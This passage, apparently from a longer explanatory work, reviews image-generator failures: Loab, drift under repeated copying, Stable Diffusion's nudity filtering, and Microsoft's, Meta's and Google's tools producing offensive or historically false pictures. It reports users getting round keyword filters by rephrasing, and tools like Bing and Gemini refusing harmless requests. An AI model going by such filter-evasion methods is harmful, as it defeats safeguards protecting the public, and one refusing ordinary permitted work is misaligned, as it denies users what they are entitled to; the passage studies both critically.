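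The published pictures show that a negative prompt with no violent words could produce a grim face, and that blending this face with harmless pictures could produce gore, but not how often either happened. Swanson said she had at least a thousand pictures influenced by Loab, and she chose which to post. She left out the most disturbing ones, which may have made the results look milder, but her selection may also have made Loab look more persistent than she was. The journalist Max Read pointed out that many of the unsettling figures in the thread didn't look much like Loab, and he thought it unsurprising that parts of a creepy woman's picture would survive when someone kept blending it with others.

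Swanson never named the generator. She told PC Gamer that this was because so many of the pictures were gory, but it meant that nobody else could repeat the experiment on the same system. She also said that the pattern seemed to hold in several generators, though she hadn't tested this extensively. She claimed that most celebrities' faces became distorted after a round of blending, while Loab's hardly changed. To test this, someone would have to put Loab and a few dozen other faces through the same blends, then ask people who didn't know the story which faces they could still recognise.

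Read also shared Matthew Skala's geometrical explanation for why one face might keep turning up. In a rectangular room, the furthest point from almost anywhere on the floor is one of the four corners. If latent space is somewhat similar, many unrelated negative prompts could lead to the same few places. Skala acknowledged that this doesn't explain why one of those places would contain Loab, or why she is so unpleasant, except that whatever is there has to look like something.

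Read suggested that a generator tuned to make attractive pictures would tend to make ugly ones when a prompt is given a negative weight. This may be part of the explanation, but the opposite of "Brando" was a dull logo, so a negative weight doesn't reliably produce horror. The gore may have a simpler explanation. Loab looks injured and distressed, and many pictures of people who look like that come from horror films, so a generator that blends such a face with a strange tunnel could easily produce something like a horror film scene.

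Pfefferkorn and Sunde were more interested in why people described all this as a haunting. They compared it with the spirit photography of the 1860s, when the American photographer William Mumler claimed to photograph the spirits of the dead and many bereaved people believed him. They also thought Loab looked androgynous, with stubble on the lip and jaw, and noted that the press had accepted without question Swanson's description of her as a woman.

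The gory images came from blending a sad face with angels. Neither input breaks any rule, so only an output filter could have caught the results.

### A hundred copies of one picture

In 2025 ChatGPT users began uploading a picture and asking for an exact replica. TechRadar's *ChatGPT viral trend gone wrong* described how one Reddit user did this 101 times with a photograph of the actor Dwayne Johnson, using each result to make the next. The first copy was already slightly wrong. Johnson's clothes changed, then his mouth, and eventually every recognisable feature disappeared, leaving abstract shapes in bright colours.

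A computer can copy a picture file perfectly any number of times, but an image generator asked for a copy has to make a new picture from its internal representation of the old one. That representation usually leaves out some information. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives dimensions that work out to 16,384 numbers for a picture of 512 × 512 pixels, which contains 786,432 colour values, 48 times as many. The decoder, which turns those numbers back into a picture, has to fill in fine detail from patterns it learned in training. ChatGPT's image generator works differently, and OpenAI hasn't published the equivalent figures, but the results show that it didn't preserve everything either.

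Errors too small to notice in a single copy can add up over many copies. Suppose the redness of each point is a number from 0 to 255, and each copy raises it by 1 on average, with a random error of about 1 in either direction. After 100 copies, the random errors partly cancel out and typically amount to about √100 = 10, but the systematic error amounts to 100, which is enough to turn a grey wall pink. A generator may have similar small biases in the width of a face, the shape of a mouth or the pattern on a shirt.

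The generator also has no way to correct earlier mistakes if it receives only the latest copy. When one copy turns a collar into a scarf, the next copy starts from a picture of a man in a scarf. A slightly more realistic model of the process treats each copy as moving the picture a fraction r of the way towards some other picture m, which the generator would reproduce without changing. After k copies, the remaining share of the difference between the original and m is

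(1 − r)ᵏ

If r is 3 percent, 97 percent of the difference remains after one copy, but less than 5 percent remains after 101. The picture m needn't be attractive or even recognisable, since it's only the point where the errors no longer change the picture.

This model may also explain Swanson's claim that Loab's face lasted through repeated processing and Dwayne Johnson's didn't, without either face being special. If Loab's face started close to such a stopping point and Johnson's started far away, hers would survive and his would change a lot. This is only a possibility, because Swanson used a different system and blended different pictures rather than copying one.

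The copies went wrong because ChatGPT accepted a task its image tool couldn't perform. As with the missing photograph, ordinary software could have handled the request, in this case by returning the same file. Asking for the copies broke no rule, and a content filter would have had no reason to intervene.

### Nudity filters and the human body

The third case began with an attempt to make an image generator safer. Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and anyone could download it. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that it came with a filter for sexual pictures, but people who ran it on their own computers could easily switch the filter off. The developers had trained the model on LAION-5B, an enormous collection of pictures from the web that included pornography and some child sexual abuse material. People soon used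 versions of the model to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent.

Since users could remove the filters from a downloaded model, Stability AI removed pornography from the training data for version 2.0, which came out in November 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users it had to choose between a model that could make pictures of children and one that could make pornography, because a model that could do both might combine them.

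Stable Diffusion 2.0's developers filtered its training pictures with a classifier that estimates the probability that a picture is unsafe, a score called punsafe. The model card gives the threshold as 0.1 and describes it as conservative. At that threshold, the developers discarded a picture even if the classifier rated it 85 percent likely to be harmless. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a paper on faster image generators, also describes its threshold as conservative, but it uses 0.2, and more than 90 percent of the pictures in its collection scored below that.

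A filter that removes only a tenth of a collection can remove a third of its pictures of people, if 30 percent of the collection shows people and everything the filter removes comes from that group. The filter would presumably remove beach photographs, underwear advertisements and paintings of nudes first, and a model can also learn from these pictures how limbs join a body.

Users complained almost at once. Some objected to the filter on principle, including a moderator of a group devoted to AI pornography, who told The Decoder that nobody stops an artist's brush from painting certain things. Mostaque replied that users could add such material by training the model further themselves. Others found that the model had become worse at depicting people in general. Stability AI agreed, writing that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to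 work harder to get good pictures of them. The data had improved the model's pictures of buildings and landscapes.

Version 2.1 followed on 7 December 2022, about two weeks later. The *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face adapted from the original, gives the new threshold as 0.98. At that setting, the filter discards a picture only when the classifier is almost certain it's unsafe. Stability AI said that the new setting still removed adult content but caught fewer harmless pictures by mistake, and that the new model drew anatomy and hands better.

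This is good evidence that the filter damaged version 2.0, but the filter wasn't the only thing that changed. Stability AI trained the finished 2.0 model for longer instead of retraining it from scratch with the looser filter, and the extra training might have improved the hands anyway. The larger of the two main versions had 55,000 more steps of training with the old threshold and then 155,000 with the new one. Comparing the model before and after the switch would have come closer to isolating the filter's effect, but the company's announcement offered only sample pictures. The 2.0 model card's warning that people "may not be generated properly" doesn't settle the question either, because the developers based the card on the one for version 1.

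The problem returned in June 2024, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and called it its most sophisticated image generator yet. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reported that it kept producing monsters. Requests for a woman lying on grass became the standard demonstration, because they produced misplaced limbs or bodies that didn't fit together. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* described a Reddit forum full of mangled hands and upside-down women.

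Many users blamed another nudity filter, and they had some reason to. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), Stability AI's research paper on Stable Diffusion 3, had reported that the researchers removed sexually explicit pictures before training, but it gives no threshold. Justin Maier, the chief executive of the model-sharing site Civitai, also blamed the company's concern with safety, which he thought was really a concern with liability. He had earlier argued that a model that never learns certain parts of the body will also get other parts wrong, such as fingers. Civitai hosts many models for making adult pictures, so it had an interest in that conclusion.

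404 Media's reporter didn't know whether the users were right, and Stability AI didn't answer his questions. He also mentioned that some users got better bodies by putting sexual words in the negative prompt. The model may have learned to associate those words with badly formed bodies, but negative prompts have such unpredictable effects that a few users' successes are weak evidence of what was in the training data.

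Stability AI came closest to an explanation in July, when its *License Update* acknowledged serious problems with "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". That partly supports the users' theory, because a nudity filter could easily make pictures of people lying down rare. They could also be rare because people post far more pictures of themselves standing up on the web. The company didn't say which explanation was right. Filtering therefore remains a reasonable hypothesis for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, although the company did acknowledge it as a cause for version 2.0.

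Stability AI promised a much better version within weeks but didn't release one until October. Its announcement, *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, admitted that the June model "didn't fully meet our standards or our communities' expectations" and said the company had chosen to build a better model instead of a quick fix. It released two large models first, then a new Medium model on 29 October with changes to its design and training. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) noted that the announcement included a picture of a woman lying on grass. Stability AI didn't say whether it had relaxed the filter, so the improvement doesn't show what had gone wrong with the June model.

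The 2.0 model card counts gore and pictures that people would foreseeably find disturbing as misuse only when someone makes them intentionally, so a user who asked for a woman on a lawn and got a heap of limbs had not misused the model. When people can download and alter a model, the training data is one of the few places where its developer can enforce a lasting rule. In version 2.0, enforcing the rule against one kind of disturbing picture there seems to have produced another kind.

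### Crowded pictures in 2026

Some of these faults probably persist in newer models. Anyone running an open diffusion model that supports negative prompts can still ask for the opposite of something, but nobody can check whether Loab still appears without knowing which model Swanson used. Repeated copying should still cause drift in any system that redraws the whole picture, though a more accurate system would take more copies to ruin the picture.

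Malformed bodies have become less common in simple pictures, but they still appeared in crowded ones at the start of 2026. In January, Sukhareva (2026, *ChatGPT Creates Monsters*) asked Image-1.5, then OpenAI's newest image generator, for a picture of 100 animals with their names underneath. The result looked fine from a distance, but close up it included a cross between a moth and a bird of prey, a starfish with muscular legs and a nightmarish kitten. Further attempts were of about the same quality. The animals got worse towards the end of the picture. Entering the same request twice in one prompt reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

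The task is hard partly because each animal gets so little of the picture. BLIP3o-NEXT, the combined system described earlier, represents a small picture with 729 tokens, which would leave about seven for each animal and its label. OpenAI's generator may use many more, but it still has to divide them among 100 animals. Its predecessor in ChatGPT made pictures piece by piece. If this one does too, an early mistake can also affect everything after it, much as a mistake in one copy of Dwayne Johnson affected all the later ones. That would fit the decline Sukhareva saw towards the end.

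The more animals a picture has, the more likely it is to contain a monster. If a generator draws each animal correctly 98 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that a picture of 100 animals has no monsters is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. OpenAI has released two newer image generators since Sukhareva's test, and they may well do better. But even at 99.9 percent accuracy per animal, about a tenth of such pictures would contain at least one monster.

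## Cartoon characters and violent scenes in Microsoft's image tools, 2023–2024

In October 2023 Microsoft got into trouble with an image generator that drew well, unlike Stable Diffusion, which produced mangled bodies because it drew badly. On the 3rd, according to Media Matters, the company gave all Bing users free access to DALL·E 3, then OpenAI's newest image generator, through a tool called Bing Image Creator. Around the same time, people began sharing pictures of children's characters flying aircraft towards the Twin Towers.

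### Kirby in the cockpit

The news site 404 Media drew attention to the pictures, and its *Behind the Blog* describes how its reporter made about 50 of them. One showed Kirby, the round pink hero of a Nintendo game series, in a cockpit with two skyscrapers ahead. Other users put SpongeBob SquarePants or Mickey Mouse in the pilot's seat. Motherboard's own tests produced pictures of Mickey Mouse holding an assault rifle and of Disney characters as guards at Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where American soldiers abused prisoners.

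Microsoft had tried to prevent pictures of the September 11 attacks. According to Kotaku (2023), Image Creator checked prompts against a long list of banned words and refused any that mentioned "terrorism", "9/11" or "Twin Towers". Users got around the list by describing the scene without naming it, asking for a character, an aircraft and some tall buildings, all of which appear in many harmless requests. MobileSyrup reported that 404 Media's request didn't mention New York, yet the buildings in the picture looked like the World Trade Center.

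The generator probably added the towers because of its training data. Many of the web's pictures of an aircraft heading for two tall buildings must show the September 11 attacks. The word list kept the name of the attacks out of the prompt, but the rest of the description was enough for the generator to depict them.

Kotaku argued that the system was oblivious, since it had only drawn Kirby near generic skyscrapers and people supplied the meaning. That is partly right, because a generator can produce an offensive or funny picture without understanding why it is offensive or funny. But it had learned which things appear together, and sometimes that was enough to recreate a particular atrocity. In Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023), investigators gave Image Creator a description of a cartoon bear in a violent scene with a militant group they didn't name, and it reproduced the look of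 an Islamic State execution.

Bellingcat gave the same description to Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Stable Diffusion. All three struggled with it, and some of their pictures left out the prisoner's pose or wrote the bear's name on the flag. This weakness was in effect an accidental safeguard, because a generator that can't arrange several things correctly can't easily make a picture that is offensive because of how they are arranged. DALL·E 3 followed complicated prompts better, so it needed better filters.

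As far as Bellingcat could tell, Image Creator had a prompt filter, apparently based on keywords, and an output filter. To block the Kirby pictures, the output filter would have had to recognise a terrorist attack in a cheerful cartoon without blood or nudity. It also missed easier cases, and Image Creator's pictures contained more explicit Nazi symbols than those of the other three generators. The prompt filter refused the best-known names from Nazi history but often accepted obscure ones.

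People disagreed about how much this mattered. The 404 Media reporter did not object to memes in which a video game character commits terrorism. But users of 4chan, an anonymous forum with a long history of hate speech, were using Image Creator to make antisemitic propaganda. Media Matters found hundreds of cases of users sharing links to the tool, in posts that had more than 100,000 replies in total.

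Microsoft told reporters that it was investigating, and it seems to have blocked more phrases. The Verge reported, in an article that Techyes (2023) republished, that "twin towers" and "world trade center" no longer worked but that the generator still drew the towers if users changed a few words. Kotaku had described "Twin Towers" as already banned, so it isn't clear how much of the block was new.

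In November, Bing also briefly banned the word "Disney" from prompts, after the company reportedly complained. People had been making fake film posters with Disney's logo, including one for a cartoon about the Holocaust. 404 Media tested the ban on a Monday morning and got a slightly blurry Disney logo by describing the company instead of naming it. A few minutes later, prompts containing "Disney" worked again and produced perfect logos.

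### A cat in a cowboy hat

The same tool refused requests that almost nobody would object to. In late September, 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reported that Image Creator wouldn't draw Julius Caesar petting a cat or Marcus Aurelius riding a unicorn. The tool accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius" on their own, as well as Caligula, Nero, Genghis Khan and Vlad the Impaler. 404 Media wondered whether the system associated Caesar with paintings of his assassination, but that wouldn't explain the refusal of Marcus Aurelius, who died of natural causes. Microsoft replied that it was taking "a measured approach" and would adjust the tool as it received feedback.

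Complaints increased after the wider launch. Bing refused to draw a cat with a cowboy hat and boots, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator Users Receive Content Warning For Harmless Prompts* reported that it also refused to draw a man breaking a server rack with a sledgehammer. A Windows Central journalist who had made cartoon zombie pictures one week found that Bing blocked them the next.

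Bing Image Creator had a "surprise me" button that produced a picture from a random prompt, and IBTimes UK relayed an estimate that the tool censored about 30 percent of the results. Users didn't choose these prompts, so suspicious requests can't explain the refusals. Microsoft's own prompts may have contained banned words, the output filter may have been too strict, or the generator may have added something that the filter was right to block.

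PetaPixel's *Bing DALL-E 3 Users Left Frustrated Because of ‘Microsoft’s Censorship’* (2023) describes a user who asked for people dancing on a cake and got a woman in a ballerina dress standing next to a cake. The user then described that picture in a new prompt, and Bing blocked the request. If the prompt filter blocked it, that filter rejected a description of a picture the output filter had just allowed.

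Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of the tool, said on 11 October that the company was looking into the reports and improving its moderation (Windows Central, *Bing Image Creator's biggest flaw may soon be fixed by Microsoft*). In December 2024, Windows Latest (2024) was still reporting restrictions on descriptions as ordinary as "short black hair".

### Why a word list fails in both directions

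A simple word list blocks any prompt that contains a banned word. It can stop the Kirby picture's combination of a cartoon character, an aircraft and two towers only by banning one of those elements everywhere, for example by refusing every request that mentions an aircraft. Blocking only the combination requires a rule that checks for all three elements together.

There are too many combinations of words for Microsoft to have listed those instead. A thousand ordinary words can form about 166 million sets of three, and someone would have to decide which are offensive. Even then, people could describe the same things in other words. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, published in October 2023, includes word lists among several safeguards, along with prompt classifiers and refusals by ChatGPT. OpenAI said it used several layers partly because it had found that harmless words, which it called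 "visual synonyms", could stand in for forbidden content.

Banning a word also affects innocent users more than determined ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 prompts contain a certain word and ten of them come from people who want a forbidden picture. If Microsoft bans the word and nine of those ten people get around the ban by rephrasing, it has prevented one forbidden picture and mistakenly refused 990 other prompts. Lifting the ban would end those refusals, but anyone could then get the forbidden picture by asking for it plainly.

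Word lists are cheap to run and predictable, and a company can add a phrase within minutes of reading about it in the news. They also work reasonably well for terms that have almost no innocent use. A classifier that considers the whole prompt can take combinations of words into account, though tests of newer systems still find both forbidden pictures and needless refusals. No prompt filter could have blocked the pictures a Microsoft engineer reported next, because the prompts were innocent and the generator added the disturbing content.

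### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones was a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft who didn't work on its image tools but tested them in his spare time. He focused on Copilot Designer, the Copilot assistant's image tool, which also used DALL·E 3. He set out his findings in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, with his earlier letters attached.

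The phrase "car accident" gave Jones a picture of a woman kneeling in front of a car in only her underwear, and others of women in lingerie sitting on the bonnet or walking in front of the car. He also wrote that "pro choice", a term for supporting abortion rights, routinely produced insensitive or alarming pictures. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* describes some of them, such as demons eating infants and Darth Vader holding a drill to a baby's head. A longer request about teenagers playing a game produced many realistic pictures of children with assault rifles.

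Jones sent the board committee more than 200 examples. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many pictures he made in three months of testing, and he said the sexualised women appeared in only some of the "car accident" pictures. But Engadget reported that the broadcaster CNBC had recreated nearly every scenario with the standard version of the tool, so the problem can't have been limited to Jones's account.

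Neither phrase suggests these pictures the way an apology suggests an unpleasant photograph. The most likely source is again the training data. Advertisers and magazines have posed women on cars for decades, and a model could learn that association well enough to reproduce it in pictures of a crash. Opponents of abortion often illustrate the words "pro choice" with gruesome pictures, so a model trained on captions might connect the phrase with its opponents' view of it. Nobody outside the companies has been able to check either explanation.

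OpenAI had already acknowledged part of the problem in its system card, where it wrote that harmless prompts could occasionally lead to suggestive pictures, especially of women. Jones cited this as proof that both companies had known from the start. The passage describes an early version of DALL·E 3, and OpenAI built an output classifier for such pictures before release. It therefore shows that OpenAI knew about the tendency, but Jones's own pictures are better evidence that the finished product still had it.

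Jones also told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the issues in Copilot Designer (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). Both products used DALL·E 3, and OpenAI had told Bellingcat in October that Microsoft applied its own safeguards to the model. If Jones was right, the difference between the products came from the safeguards around the model.

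### Whom Jones told

On 1 December 2023, Jones first reported a technique that he believed got past some of DALL·E 3's filters. His managers sent him to Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. Microsoft closed the case the same day because the report didn't seem to involve a threat to its network or accounts. In its reply, which Jones later gave to GeekWire, the company suggested that he try OpenAI's website. He reported the technique there on 9 December and heard nothing.

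On 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL·E 3 until it was safer. His manager told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the letter deleted. He deleted it and, by his account, never received the explanation he had been promised.

In late January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread online, and 404 Media linked them to a group that used Microsoft Designer and other tools. Jones then wrote to two US senators, a US representative and Washington state's attorney general. He also met Senate staff. In February he described the "car accident" and "pro choice" pictures in an internal post that got more than 70,000 views, and he spoke to the managers responsible for Copilot Designer.

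On 6 March he wrote to the board committee and to Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. He asked the board to commission independent investigations of how Microsoft handled reports like his and why it kept marketing the product without disclosing the risks. He asked the agency to help warn parents and teachers. The agency confirmed receiving the letter but said nothing more.

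According to Jones, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that forwarded them to five employees, with no tracking number and no promised response time. A senior manager of Copilot Designer told him that complaints sent there about the product didn't reach the product team. Jones also alleged that the team received over 1,000 complaints a day and lacked the staff to investigate them all.

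### Microsoft's reply and the blocked phrases

Microsoft rejected Jones's first complaint in January. It said it had investigated the technique he reported and found that it didn't bypass the filters in any of its image products. OpenAI said the same about its own systems. Jones didn't explain the technique in his published letters, so outsiders can't judge who was right. The dispute has little bearing on his March letters, which concern ordinary prompts such as "car accident".

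In March Microsoft thanked Jones for studying and testing its technology, and repeated that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels". The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), citing CNBC, had reported by 8 March that Copilot was now blocking the phrases "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. Copilot also refused the request for teenagers with rifles and warned that users could lose access after repeated violations. Stuff (2024) tried the three phrases and confirmed that they no longer worked.

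Microsoft even blocked the misspelling "pro choce", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*. That suggests someone was adding reported prompts to a list one at a time, much as the company had done with the Twin Towers. The tools still generated violent pictures of car crashes and pictures of Disney characters.

The new blocks made little sense as enforcement of a rule. Both "pro choice" and "pro life" are ordinary political labels, and a supporter of either side who wanted a poster now got a warning. The problem was what the generator added to these prompts, and it could presumably add the same things to other requests about abortion. A person who types "pro choice" and gets a demon hasn't misused the generator, but HotHardware's *Microsoft Is Blocking Terms That Cause Its AI To Go Rogue* quotes a statement in which Microsoft said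 its additional controls would "mitigate misuse of the system".

### The content policy and the age rating

As of March 2026, Microsoft's content policy for Image Creator forbids using it to make adult content, graphic violence or gore, hate speech, or anything that "depicts an act of terrorism". The 2024 wording may have differed slightly, but Bellingcat had quoted part of the terrorism rule in October 2023, and 404 Media had listed sex, violence, gore and hate speech among the content the terms banned.

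A picture of Kirby about to hit the Twin Towers falls under the terrorism rule, even though Kirby is a cartoon character. The pictures of demons eating infants presumably count as gore. Those of women in underwear are harder to classify, since a lingerie advertisement isn't necessarily adult content. No specific rule covers teenagers holding rifles or drinking, although the policy ends with a ban on any other activity that significantly harms people or society.

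Like Google's policy, Microsoft's mostly restricts users. The person who typed "car accident" had broken no rule, and Microsoft made no promises about what the tool would not add to the picture.

Copilot Designer's Android app was rated "E for Everyone", and a Super Bowl advertisement for Copilot used the slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." Jones asked Microsoft to change the rating to "Mature 17+" and add a warning to the product. He said the company had done neither by the time he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission. A mature rating would have described the product more accurately while Microsoft worked on the filters, though it wouldn't have removed any pictures.

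### Stickers and phone apps

Meta had the same problem in October 2023 with an AI tool for making stickers, the small cartoon pictures that people send in chats. Hyperallergic's *Meta's AI Sticker Generator Proves We Can't Be Trusted* noted that the company had suggested prompts such as a pizza playing basketball. Users made child soldiers, Nintendo characters with guns and a nude Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, according to The Verge's *Facebook’s new AI-generated stickers are lewd, rude, and occasionally nude* (2023). Meta had warned in a research paper that the underlying model could produce offensive pictures despite "multiple hours" of red-teaming. The Decoder's *The Internet is already having "fun" with Meta's generative AI stickers* quoted that phrase with some scepticism.

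Most of those users were trying to be rude. In November, *WhatsApp's AI shows gun-wielding children when prompted with 'Palestine'* (Bhuiyan, 2023) reported a case closer to Jones's. Searches for "Palestinian", "Palestine" and "Muslim boy Palestinian" in WhatsApp's version of the tool returned stickers of a gun or a boy with a gun, while "Israeli boy" returned children reading and playing football. The results varied between users, but the Guardian confirmed them in its own tests.

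Google had a similar problem in August 2024 with Pixel Studio, an image app for its new Pixel 9 phones. Like Gemini at the time, the app couldn't make pictures of people, but it could draw cartoon characters. Digital Trends used plain requests to get pictures of Paddington Bear on a crucifix and Mickey Mouse as a slave owner. 9to5Google (2024) got cartoon characters in German uniforms from the Second World War, some with Nazi symbols, and saw a picture from Digital Trends of a character shooting in a school among dead children.

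Pixel Studio seems to have had a word list too. Tom's Guide's *It’s shockingly easy to make offensive AI images with the Pixel 9* found that the app blocked terms such as "nazi" but that the filter was easy to get around. Google then appeared to block the reported prompts, though Digital Trends said some still worked. By 2026 the app had stopped making pictures, and Google's *Create images with Pixel Studio* sent users to Gemini. The page gives no reason, and the change came too long after the 2024 reports to treat it as a response to them.

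The ban on depicting people was a sensible precaution against deepfakes, but it did not address cruelty, hate or gore. If anything, it encouraged people who wanted shocking pictures to use cartoon characters. A filter trained mostly on photographs of violence might also be worse at detecting violence in cartoons, though none of these companies has said whether that was a cause.

### The same pictures in newer tools

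In November 2025, two years after the Bing episode, Gemini made a picture of Mickey Mouse flying a plane into the Twin Towers. Ricker (2025), in *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel*, tested Nano Banana Pro, the image generator Google had just added to the chatbot. It also made pictures of the White House on fire and of a second gunman at Dealey Plaza, where an assassin shot President Kennedy. The Verge's testers encountered few filters, though they described Gemini as normally heavily filtered.

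NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, gave the same generator 30 false claims that had recently spread online. The generator illustrated all 30 on the first attempt, so its true success rate for claims like these was probably above 90 percent. Google marks the pictures with a visible watermark and an invisible one, but NewsGuard found that users could crop out the visible one.

Nano Banana Pro could also make unwanted changes. When a Verge reporter asked it for a greetings card, it removed the reporter's clothes, according to Briefly's *Google's new AI image creator took my shirt off*. One bare chest is much milder than what Jones found, and a single case can't show how often this happens. But it's the same kind of fault as the underwear at the car accident, in a generator two years newer.

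By 2026 the most prominent case was ChatGPT's response to users who asked it to restore a photograph but didn't send one. Digital Trends, which had also tested Pixel Studio, compared the two in *I asked ChatGPT to restore an image* (2026) and thought ChatGPT's behaviour was more worrying. That is reasonable if the comparison concerns what users asked for, because Pixel Studio's testers had requested Mickey Mouse as a slave owner, while the ChatGPT users hadn't mentioned a naked man with the head of a fish.

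## Gemini's historically false pictures of people, 2024

About two weeks before Shane Jones wrote to Microsoft's board, Google switched off part of its image generator because a correction meant to prevent stereotypes was producing absurd pictures. Google's Gemini chatbot had started making pictures of people in early February 2024. By the third week of the month, users of X were posting Gemini pictures that showed American founders, German soldiers and popes as the wrong race or sex.

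### Founders, soldiers and popes

The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) described the best-known example. When asked for a portrait of one of America's founding fathers, Gemini showed four men in colonial dress, none of them white, including a Native American man in a traditional headdress. When asked for a Viking, it showed a Black woman, among others, and when asked for a pope, it showed an Indian woman and a Black man.

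Gemini's pictures of German soldiers in 1943 caused the most offence. In a Verge article excerpted on downes.ca, the soldiers appear to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. According to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*, the user who posted similar pictures had got round a filter that blocked the plain request. So the filter against Nazi pictures had failed before the correction for diversity made the result ridiculous.

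The pope is a weaker example than the soldiers because "a pope" could mean a future or imaginary one. The Post pointed out that several cardinals then seen as possible successors to Pope Francis were Black Africans. But the Catholic Church doesn't allow women to become pope.

Other complaints concerned ordinary requests. Quartz reported that a former Google employee had asked for an Australian woman and a German woman, then complained that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* relayed an observation that the chatbot seemed to refuse every request for pictures of white men. But shortly before the pause, a Post reporter tried six requests that didn't mention race, including ones for an engineer and a teacher, and got pictures of white people. The fault was evidently inconsistent, and nobody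 outside Google knows how common it was.

On 21 February Google said that showing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". The next morning it paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

### How a correction for variety goes wrong

The correction existed because image generators don't show much variety without it. Their developers train them largely on pictures from American and European websites. When OpenAI gave an early version of DALL·E 3 to a small group of users in 2023, the people in its pictures were mostly white, young and female. A chatbot also seldom has information about who is using it, so a varied set of pictures is more likely to include one the user wants.

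OpenAI had been correcting for this since July 2022. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a new technique that the company applied whenever a prompt mentioned a person, such as a "firefighter", without specifying race or gender. Users then became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. A spokesperson told New Scientist that the technique added a race and gender to such prompts. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to describe people more diversely when it rewrote a request. The company warned that early versions sometimes overdid this, adding people to scenes or giving human characteristics to nonhuman things.

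A simple model shows how such a correction can produce an Asian founding father. Let P(g | prompt) be the probability that the uncorrected generator shows a person from group g, and let q(g) be the share of that group the correction aims for. If the correction changes a fraction λ of requests, the new probability is

P′(g | prompt) = (1 − λ) × P(g | prompt) + λ × q(g)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the uncorrected generator shows a white person 90 percent of the time when someone asks for a teacher. The correction adds one of four groups, picked at random, to every prompt, so λ is 1 and q is 25 percent for each group. Only a quarter of the teachers are then white, and a user who asks for four pictures will usually see several groups.

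Then someone asks for an American founder. The uncorrected generator shows a white man 99 percent of the time, which in this case is accurate. But the request doesn't mention race, so the correction treats it like the request for a teacher, and the share of white founders also falls to a quarter. In a set of four pictures, there is a 32 percent chance that none of the founders are white and a 0.4 percent chance that all four are.

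The remedy is to set λ close to 1 for the teacher and to 0 for the founder, which is difficult. A program can easily check whether a prompt contains a word for race or gender. "A German soldier in 1943" contains neither, but it strongly implies a white man because the German army of 1943 consisted overwhelmingly of white men. The correction therefore requires some historical knowledge, applied reliably. If it wrongly changed one founder request in ten, about 30 percent of the sets of four would still contain at least one false founder, compared with 4 percent without any correction.

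### Google's account and the outsiders' guesses

On Friday 23 February, Google published an explanation by Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had built the feature on its Imagen 2 model and tuned it to avoid violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. It had also tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity.

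Raghavan named two faults. The tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and over time the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, refusing harmless prompts that it misclassified as sensitive. The combination must have been especially annoying, because a user who got a picture of people of the wrong race would try again and ask for white people, and Gemini might refuse that request.

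AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* called Raghavan's account a "partial explanation". He didn't say whether the tuning changed the user's prompt, the generator itself or which finished pictures were shown. He also didn't explain why the model had grown more cautious within three weeks of its launch.

Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's work on AI ethics, suggested two possible explanations to the Post. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts without showing them to users, or Gemini might have made more pictures than it displayed, say ten, and ranked those with darker-skinned people first.

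Reordering alone does not easily explain the pictures of the founders. If the generator makes a non-white founder 1 percent of the time, the chance of finding at least four among ten pictures is about two in a million. If it makes one 10 percent of the time, the chance is still only about 1 percent. Words added to the prompt can easily produce four non-white founders, so they are the more likely cause. Platformer also stated as fact that Gemini was rewriting prompts.

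*Google's Culture of Fear*, an article by Solana based on anonymous interviews with Google employees, gives the most detailed account. By this account, Gemini sent each picture request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite prompts for diversity. Google had trained that model on examples written by another language model, which followed several pages of diversity instructions. A request for a car mechanic might become requests for an Asian mechanic, an African American woman with a wrench and a Native American in a hard hat. The image generator then checked the new prompts against the ordinary safety rules, made the pictures and checked those too.

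Solana despises Google's diversity policies and names none of these sources, so the details should be read with some caution. They do fit the pictures and Mitchell's first guess, and Google is known to run a prompt rewriter for developers who use Imagen. But Google has not confirmed that Gemini worked this way.

### Why a better filter wouldn't have helped

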